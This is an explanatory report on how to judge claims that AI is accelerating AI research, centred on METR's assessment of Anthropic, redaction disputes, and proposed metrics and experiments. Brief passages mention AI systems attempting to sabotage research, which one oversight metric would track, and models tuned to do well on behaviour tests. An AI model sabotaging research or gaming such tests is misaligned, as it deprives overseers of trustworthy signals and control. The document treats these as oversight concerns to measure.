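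Some evidence supports this picture. In METR's speedrun experiments, agents made quick gains and then levelled off. Cunningham and Shetty also describe a project from March 2026 in which Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. These were real improvements that Karpathy had missed, but most were adjustments to settings rather than new ideas. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem that spring was equivalent to between a week and a month of a professional's work.

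The model covers only agents that work alone, so it leaves out the help people get from AI, which could raise the human rate of picking. It also assumes that people's discoveries don't create new work for agents. But a person who invents a new optimiser gives agents new settings to tune. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge both gaps, and either could make AI's effect larger or longer-lasting than a series of separate jumps.

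The jumps can also compound, because the improvements agents find can make the next generation of agents more capable. The process becomes self-sustaining if doubling agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's time horizon. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pre-training has relatively few, since testing an idea at scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can try many small changes cheaply.

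Some of the easier branches may also run out soon. If a company's code already uses its chips at 50% of their top speed, AI can at most double that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that such limits could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts AI can't improve become the main limit on progress. Similarly, deciding what to try takes up most of a project's time once AI has made the coding fast.

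## A full test inside one company: METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the records needed to test the inflection claim. Anthropic opened many of its own to METR, which worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). No other public test of the claim has drawn on so much inside information. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference.

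### What METR could see

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to METR's list of the data it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for its internal models, along with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them. It also supplied past figures for algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, compute figures for many kinds of training, and headcounts. Other records covered code output, spending on AI agents, surveys of each team, and research that AI had done on its own. Some attributed progress to particular employees. METR also conducted about 15 interviews.

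Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests and kept especially sensitive topics out of the interviews. METR called its supply of information "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Much of it came through two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR believes the two know as much as anyone at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up AI development. Their help must have prevented many mistakes, but it also means that Anthropic's own researchers prepared some of the data METR saw.

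METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Before the assessment, METR's team thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because some input other than training compute would have to grow remarkably fast to cause it.

### The measured change of pace

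METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that, by this measure, the company made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. If the index had been rising 14 points a year, it would now be rising about 27, with an interval of 21 to 39.

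METR's overall judgement is "around twice the rate", but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, which covers only the noise in one index and assumes that the index is a good one and that the trend bent once. METR's range also allows for doubts about those assumptions and for the evidence Anthropic kept private. Most of the METR staff on the project came to this view, but some disagreement remained.

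The interval lies well above 1, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version still gave a figure of about 2. These checks make it less likely that one odd model or benchmark produced the result, but they can't rule out a problem that affects every version, such as an unrepresentative baseline.

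The baseline is mostly reasonable. It starts in March 2024, about when the industry's trend steepened, so it excludes the much slower years before reasoning models. But METR sees reasons to think Anthropic's own growth was unusually low between 2023 and 2025. If the company's normal pace were 20% higher than the baseline, the acceleration would fall from 1.9× to about 1.6×.

METR lists several other ways it could be wrong, according to a German translation of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. But the models' real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index. In mathematics, for example, AI's test scores haven't started rising much faster, yet AI has begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

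METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a straight-line trend would hide. If Anthropic's pace climbed evenly from its old level in October 2025 to 2.8 times that level a year later, the average over the year would be 1.9×, which matches METR's estimate but is well below the pace at the end of the year.

### How unreleased models turn a jump into a bend

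Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published a lower estimate of the acceleration, about 1.7×, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR calls these Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, which finished in August to September, and Model 4, which finished in September to October.

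Three extra models matter this much because they came out several months after Claude Mythos, when a one-off jump and a faster rate of progress would produce different scores. Suppose Anthropic's index had been rising 14 points a year, and a model released in April 2026 scored 7 points above that trend. If this was a one-off jump, the company's best model in October 2026 would still be 7 points above the trend. If the rate had instead doubled in October 2025, the best model would by then be 14 points above it.

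That is why Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single step, even though the public models were consistent with one. It also helps explain why METR found a bend at Anthropic when the industry's public scores showed no good evidence of one up to August.

A fair comparison must use the same kind of date for every model. If an analyst dated older models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of their training, the newest scores would appear too early and the recent trend would look too steep. With a two-month gap between training and release, what looked like a year of progress would have taken 14 months, and 1.9× would shrink to about 1.6×.

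The philosopher Toby Ord objects that even the full set of scores doesn't show a doubling. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over the year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its old pace. If half a year of that came from the one-off gain, 1.4 years' worth is left.

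The jump should be subtracted only if Mythos was an unusually big step up in training compute. Anthropic's training runs were growing before October 2025 too, and the old pace includes the gains from that growth. Removing the gain from one recent run but not the earlier gains would make the recent trend look too slow. METR, which saw the figures, is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. This is evidence against Ord's reading but doesn't rule it out, because a company can keep to its usual rate of growth and still put most of a year's increase into one run.

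Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gives a different answer. He points out that the benchmark scores were only the part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That evidence may give METR good reason to believe in the doubling, but outsiders can't check how strong it is.

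Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry's trend, or about three and a half months behind. METR's 1.9× figure amounts to nearly 11 extra months of progress, so catching up could explain about a third of those months and leave an acceleration of around 1.6×. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's aren't identical.

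Catching up doesn't explain the latest part of the rise well, since the three unreleased models are better than any public model. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but checking the comparison with public data convinced him. So there is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the case for a full doubling is weaker, because each of these corrections would bring the figure down to about 1.4× to 1.6×.

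### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about that number. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Other causes, such as a hiring spree, a new store of data or a major research breakthrough, could have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think any of them can explain why it has lasted. This fits with diminishing returns, which make the effect of a one-off boost to research effort fade. To sustain the faster pace, a company needs some input that keeps growing faster than it used to, and AI help is an obvious candidate.

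The timing is also evidence for AI's role, though weaker than it looks on a chart. The bend comes in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. But METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later.

In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff mostly said that AI speeds up research by assisting people. One researcher had seen the company find promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Others reported early signs of Claude doing major research on its own in several parts of the training process. Anthropic's published figures are consistent with Claude mostly assisting. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company said in September that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90%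 of their work and led about a quarter of it, and that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time.

All of this shows that staff used AI heavily, which is necessary for METR's explanation but doesn't establish how much faster the models improved because of it. A sharper test would check whether efficiency rose most in the areas where staff relied on AI most, as it should have if AI is the cause. METR had surveys broken down by team and separate efficiency records for pre-training and reinforcement learning, the kind of data this comparison needs.

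### What the twelvefold figure is worth

In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that.

Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. A Slack poll is also not a proper sample, because people choose whether to vote, and those keenest on the new model may be the most likely to vote. As with the technical workers surveyed by METR (2026), respondents may also have reported how much faster they work, which overstates how much more they achieve.

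A twelvefold gain in staff productivity would be compatible with METR's conclusion. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and software normally supplies half of overall progress, a 12× gain makes overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. A 6× gain makes it 1.7 times as fast, and a 3× gain 1.4 times. Staff could therefore have overstated their gain fourfold and the poll would still be compatible with the lower end of METR's range, so the agreement between the two gives little support to either.

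The rise from 6× to 12× might be more informative than either number alone, but only if mostly the same people voted each time and understood the question the same way, which an informal poll does not ensure.

### AI help or more experiments

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but argues that growth in the compute used for research and development explains much of the acceleration, leaving AI responsible for less than half of it.

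METR's statement about compute doesn't answer this. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in *training* compute, but it lists experiment compute separately when it discusses possible bottlenecks. Rodriguez's summary, that METR ruled out "more computing power", is broader than METR's own wording. A company could hold the growth of its big training runs steady while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments.

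To estimate how many more it would take, we can assume that software progress tripled and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Tripling software progress would double the overall pace if software normally supplies half of it. The table shows how credit for the extra progress would divide on a logarithmic scale. The first column compares experiment compute with the level it would have reached at its old growth rate.

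| Experiment compute, relative to its old path | Labour uplift required | Labour's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 9× | 100% |
| 1.55× | 5.8× | 80% |
| 3× | 3× | 50% |
| 4× | 2.25× | 37% |

On these assumptions, METR's 80% is right if experiment compute was about one and a half times its expected level, and Tadepalli is right if it was more than three times its expected level. If experiment compute had been growing 3× a year, it would have had to grow 9× in the past year to reach three times its expected level. The result also depends on labour's weight in the formula, which is 0.5 here. If the weight is 0.3, compute needs to be only 2.2 times its expected level to explain half of the speed-up, and if it is 0.7, about 6 times.

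The many chips needed to run thousands of Claude agents could be counted either as research compute or as a cost of AI labour. Counting them as research compute would make AI's contribution look smaller. The number of experiments also tends to rise with the number of agents, because agents propose ideas that need testing.

METR saw far more of Anthropic's compute data than any other outsider, which is a reason to give its estimate more weight. But the published evidence is not enough to choose between 80% and a figure under half. Anthropic could narrow the dispute considerably by disclosing how fast its experiment compute grew per year before and after October 2025, with the chips that run agents counted separately.

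### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In return, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say where they depended on removed material. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

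Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of exactly what drives the acceleration is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR is worried about.

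That is a good argument for hiding particular techniques. If Anthropic has found a much better way to run reinforcement learning, for example, publishing a description would help every competitor. The argument is less convincing for aggregate figures. A rival would learn something from the growth rate of Anthropic's experiment compute, but little about how to copy Anthropic's research.

Anthropic had reasons to prefer both a higher and a lower estimate of how much its progress had sped up, so readers can't easily tell the direction of any bias or correct for it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. But under Anthropic's own policy, a doubling brings demanding security obligations.

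Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question either. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. But other experts could have examined it and might have noticed things that METR missed.

METR now has better terms for other work at the company. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material remain off limits. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from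 the November assessment, which METR carried out under the looser redaction rules.

### Anthropic and its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at about two years of progress in one year, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause. The company's public position on that threshold changed quickly. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it didn't believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic later put the acceleration at 1.5× or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and the Haiku 5.5 figure of 1.7× followed.

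METR reviewed Anthropic's public risk report, a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore accurate, but by only 0.03, and the uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger. Readers of the public report would have had little idea that the estimate was so close to 2.

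According to Rodriguez, the company told prospective investors in November that it might soon meet the threshold, and it now says in its latest share-offering filing that it has. It bases this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, as the policy allows.

METR's two central estimates would not clearly have been enough to pass the policy's threshold. The policy compares the company's actual pace with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI. If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI is 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. With the same 80% share, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to pass, which is near the top of METR's range.

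On this reading, Tadepalli's objection matters more than Ord's. If AI causes less than half of an acceleration, the company can never be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, because the other causes alone would bring it to more than half its actual speed. But the policy's baseline could also be the pace that Anthropic would have forecast from its old trend. In that case, a doubling of the old rate meets the threshold as long as AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on the assessment and the text of the policy.

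When METR's findings came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of its progress, its position on the threshold and new security measures. The filing gives Anthropic's position on the threshold. Rodriguez reports nothing about the company's response except that it is evaluating the implications. Anthropic's policy calls for strong protection against theft of its models and close monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold.

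## Judging the next claim

METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, and people still disagree about what it found, partly because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. The next claim of an inflection will probably come with less evidence. A company might publish a single striking chart, or announce that it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, and leave outsiders to decide how much to believe.

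### Pinning down the claim

Judging a claim starts with finding out what has supposedly sped up, because companies' thresholds don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has a "High" level for self-improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model reaches that level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could reach that level without the company's models improving any faster than before.

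A claim about pace needs a scale, a baseline and a date so that others can test it. "Our models have gained 28 points a year on the ECI since March, up from 14 in the two years before" has all three, while "AI is transforming our research" is too vague to be proved false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and many claims about speed can't be cleanly checked either.

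The scores should all use the same version of the index and the same spending per task, and every model's date should refer to the same stage of its development. The number of models above the old trend also matters. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the Opus estimate was so uncertain that, as Lee pointed out, nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real. With several models, a curve-fitting test can show whether a line with a bend predicts the newer scores better than the old line does.

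If the bend holds up, the next step is to find its cause. It helps to write down what each possible cause predicts for the next model before that model comes out, because people can fit almost any result into the view they already hold. Toner and colleagues saw this at their 2025 workshop, when models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix.

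A company's denial that its models have crossed a threshold deserves as much scrutiny as its boasts about them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic did not believe they had.

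### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose the scores really have risen faster than before. The table lists what four possible explanations for this predict. A quantity's "old path" is where it would be if it had kept growing at its earlier rate.

| Measure | More compute | A new training method | A one-time gain from AI tools | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Faster for as long as compute grows faster than it used to | A jump, then the old rate | A jump, or faster progress that fades over a year or two | Keeps getting faster |
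| Efficiency at fixed training compute | Improves at the old rate if the extra compute goes into training, faster if it goes into experiments | One large gain, mostly on tasks that suit the method | Many small gains close together, then the old rate | Improves faster with each generation |
| Experiment compute | Often above its old path | On its old path | On its old path, apart from the chips that run agents | Needn't rise above its old path |
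| Researcher uplift | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises once, then levels off | Rises with each new model |
| Next model generation | Stays on the faster trend only if compute does too | Keeps the same lead over the old trend | Keeps the same lead, or a slightly larger one | Has a much larger lead |

These explanations can overlap. A company might buy more chips in the same year that its agents become useful, and an agent might discover the new training method. In that case, only the company's research records could show how much AI contributed.

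Measuring efficiency at fixed training compute is the best way to rule out larger training runs as the cause of a speedup. It can't rule out more experiments, which Tadepalli favours as the explanation at Anthropic. Measuring researcher uplift should distinguish a new training method from better AI tools, but those measurements are unreliable. The pattern of improvement may be easier to observe. Reasoning mainly helped with mathematics and programming, whereas a general gain from AI tools should also show up in data preparation, hardware efficiency and other parts of the work.

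The next generation of models will show whether a speedup was a one-time jump or a lasting change, but it may not show whether a lasting change is self-sustaining. To test whether progress would keep speeding up without more staff and chips, a company would have to stop adding them, and none is likely to do that voluntarily.

### What only the companies know

Outsiders can test released models and estimate a company's staff numbers from sites such as LinkedIn, but they can't see how the company divides its compute between training, experiments and agents, how its unreleased models score, or which ideas came from AI. Many leading companies stopped publishing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

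The public often gets only a summary of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, lists three kinds of unpublished evidence that Anthropic relied on: its own tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and staff survey.

Toner and colleagues say disclosure is patchy because companies have little incentive to spend much on collecting such data, publishing some of it would help competitors, and companies may prefer to release figures that support the story they want to tell investors.

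In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group GovAI, proposed 14 metrics to fill the gap. About half, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage the research, mainly concern whether people can still oversee it. The table lists the metrics most useful for judging a change of pace, with the ratings Chan and colleagues gave them.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | Why it could change without more automation |
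|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Larger training runs |
| How compute divides between uses | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand, more efficient software |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs, chip prices |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | New company priorities |
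| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding, the job market |
| Staff views on productivity | High | Low | Novelty, rising expectations |

Knowing how compute is divided would do most to settle the argument about Anthropic, and it is the only metric in this table rated "high" for sensitivity. Staff opinions are the easiest to publish but the least reliable. If companies choose what to release, we should expect many surveys and few compute figures.

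Compute's share of spending can barely rise even when machines are replacing much more labour, because compute also includes training and experiments. Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers' pay, $50 million on agents, and $700 million on training and experiments. Compute is 88% of the total. If spending on agents quadruples to $200 million, that share rises only to 90%. The agents' share of spending on agents and pay alone is a much clearer signal, because it doubles from 33% to 67%.

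OpenAI has already disclosed something close to this. Inc. Russia reports that in September 2026, the work done by OpenAI's agents would have cost, at public prices, about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares. On average, each researcher was overseeing nearly six eight-hour workdays of agent work a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. The agents probably cost OpenAI less than public prices, and neither the cost comparison nor the workday count measures how much the work was worth.

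Toner and colleagues had drawn up a similar list after their workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. They marked three indicators as valuable and fairly easy to collect: the length of tasks that models can complete, companies' own measurements of algorithmic progress, and researchers' impressions. They rated the size and difficulty of the tasks that companies delegate to AI as valuable but harder to collect. One way to measure this is to count the improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. Another is to compare the compute spent on AI-designed experiments with the compute spent on human-designed ones.

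They also listed the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one, but marked it only as easy to collect. It now looks more valuable, since adding three unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7× to 1.9×. Disclosing the scores and completion dates of such models would reveal little about how the company built them.

Most of these indicators measure automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that the indicators could also miss a sudden change. Suppose AI does 95% of the research tasks, but every project still waits for a person to choose its direction. Measures of automation will be high while progress speeds up only modestly. If AI then learns to choose directions well, its share of the tasks will rise by only a few percentage points, but progress could speed up much more.

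Governments have started to ask for this information. The AI Security Institute's primer of 30 November 2026 discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. It warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to test safety measures. In a letter to the prime minister published the same day, the institute drew on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic but acknowledged that many were the companies' own estimates. It planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, including one on transparency about automated research. Britain also wants an international agreement in 2027 covering transparency and independent verification, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

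In October METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The proposal covers more than the pace of progress, but pace affects this risk because faster progress leaves less time to notice that a model is misbehaving.

### Experiments that would settle more

Better records alone would not show how much progress is due to AI tools, since companies tend to add chips, staff and AI tools at the same time. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a November 2025 article for Epoch AI that the debate about runaway software progress needs experiments. Three kinds of experiment would address the largest gaps in the evidence.

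One experiment would measure how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. A company could give similar research teams the same problem and randomly assign them very different numbers of chips. With a quarter of the usual chips, a team would progress at 50% of its normal speed if labour and compute replace each other as easily as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, and at 40% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. That difference would be hard to detect with only a few teams. With a sixteenth of the chips, the speeds would be 25% and 12%, which would be easier to tell apart. METR's speedrun tests gave every agent the same 32 chips, so they measured what agents could achieve but not how much the number of chips mattered.

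Another test would check whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Outsiders have retrained models with old and new recipes only at small sizes, so the most useful runs would be large ones that only a leading company can afford.

The third would measure researcher uplift by randomly assigning AI tools to researchers. METR's trials come closest, but many developers refused to work without AI. A company could avoid most of those refusals by giving half its researchers a new model a month before the rest, who would keep using the previous one. This would measure the uplift from one model generation to the next, which matters most for self-sustaining acceleration.

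The result could contradict a strong claim quite quickly. By the rough calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. A model 4 points better than the last would therefore have to multiply research effort by about 1.75 (1.15⁴). If labour and compute matter equally, researchers using the new model would have to be about three times (1.75²) as productive as those using the old one. A difference that large should be visible even in a small trial. The two groups would have to work on separate projects, though, so that those with the old model didn't benefit from the others' work.

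### Gaming and the cost of disclosure

A company can improve most of these numbers without improving its research. Engineers can split one change into five, and agents can run all night on work that nobody needs. A company can also tune its models to the benchmarks in an index, or measure its efficiency gains against a weak old recipe. Cotra raises a similar doubt about tests of whether models behave well, since companies may have trained their models to do well on them.

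The direction of the distortion depends on the audience. Investors may reward a company for moving fast, while a regulator might restrict it for the same reason. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies could understate their automation to avoid government intervention. It is therefore useful to compare what a company tells investors and regulators about the same period.

Accounts, payroll and chip orders are harder to distort, because companies need them for other purposes and auditors already check some of them. Raw logs are also better evidence than totals. If a company says AI led a quarter of its research, a reviewer could draw 100 projects at random, read the logs and judge whether AI or people made the main decisions. An outsider who sees only what the company selects can catch honest mistakes but may well miss deliberate deception.

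Disclosure has drawbacks. Competitors can learn from compute figures how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. Lists of what agents may do without approval can expose security weaknesses, and software that tracks researchers' time intrudes on their privacy. Still, the leading companies probably already know much about one another's general technical progress, so publishing broad figures would give away less than publishing methods.

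Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Publishing only totals would protect each company but could hide an inflection. If one of four equally important companies doubled its pace and the others didn't change, the industry average would rise by only 25%. Governments would need to look at each company separately, even if they published only industry-wide figures.

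Toner and colleagues describe a compromise in which companies give detailed information to the government and a more general version to the public. They warn that strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might give their lawyers more say over what to release. Fixed rules could also require metrics that are no longer useful. Whistleblower protections would help in extreme cases, but Toner and colleagues note that most existing laws cover only illegal conduct, and a dangerous acceleration might not break any law.

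### An invented example

Suppose a company says that AI has accelerated its progress. It reports that its engineers each merge three times as much code as a year ago, that its new model scores 6 points higher on the ECI than its last one, and that its experiment compute has doubled in a year.

The 6-point gain means little without the date of the company's last model. At the recent industry trend of 14 points a year, a company gains about 6 points every five months, so if the last model came out five months ago, progress has not sped up. If it came out three months ago, the trend would predict a gain of only 3.5 points, and the new model would be 2.5 points ahead of that. The yearly rate would have risen from 14 points to 24, or 1.7 times the old pace.

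Each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores is uncertain by about 4.2 points, so the extra 2.5 points could easily be noise.

The company also hasn't said how much training compute it used. Ten times the compute adds about 15 points, so 2.5 times adds about 6. A larger training run could account for the entire gain, even if methods didn't improve. If compute was growing as usual, a run about 1.5 times the expected size would account for the extra 2.5 points.

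By Kwa's formula, three times as much code means an uplift of 3^0.5, or 1.7×, if engineers used to spend half their time coding. If code has become longer by as much as it did in METR's first trial, the uplift drops to 1.3×. That correction may be too large, because AI was probably already writing much of the company's code a year ago. An uplift of 1.3× to 1.7× over the year is therefore a reasonable guess, unless much of the new code is of little value.

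Doubling experiment compute might even be a slowdown. If that compute used to triple every year, the company now has two thirds of what it would have had at the old rate. The table combines each possibility with the two uplift figures, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, that software normally supplies half of overall progress, and that staff numbers and training compute have grown as usual.

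| Past yearly growth in experiment compute | Experiment compute relative to its old path | Software progress relative to its old rate | Overall progress relative to its old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.67× | 0.9–1.1× | 0.96–1.04× |
| 2× | 1× | 1.1–1.3× | 1.07–1.16× |
| 1.5× | 1.33× | 1.3–1.5× | 1.15–1.26× |

Even in the most favourable case, overall progress is about 1.26 times as fast as before, well short of the 1.7 times that the benchmark seemed to show. To reach 1.7 with that much experiment compute, researchers would have to be about 4.4 times as productive as a year ago, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they are. A larger training run, a new method or noise would have to account for the rest.

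So we can reasonably conclude that the company's engineers produce more code and that AI has probably made its researchers somewhat more productive. The announcement doesn't establish that the company's models are improving faster, and it is no evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the uplift to keep rising with each model. It doesn't rule out an inflection either. The most useful additional evidence would be the training compute of both models, several years of figures for experiment compute, and a comparison of the old and new recipes at the same compute.

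If the company refuses, its next model will still provide some evidence. If that model comes out six months later, it should score about 2.5 points above the old trend if the earlier gain was a one-off jump, or about 7.5 points above if the company is improving by 24 points a year. One score near the higher figure would be a good reason to take the claim seriously, and a second model further above the old trend would make a one-off jump hard to defend. Someone would still have to find out how much compute the company had used to reach those scores.
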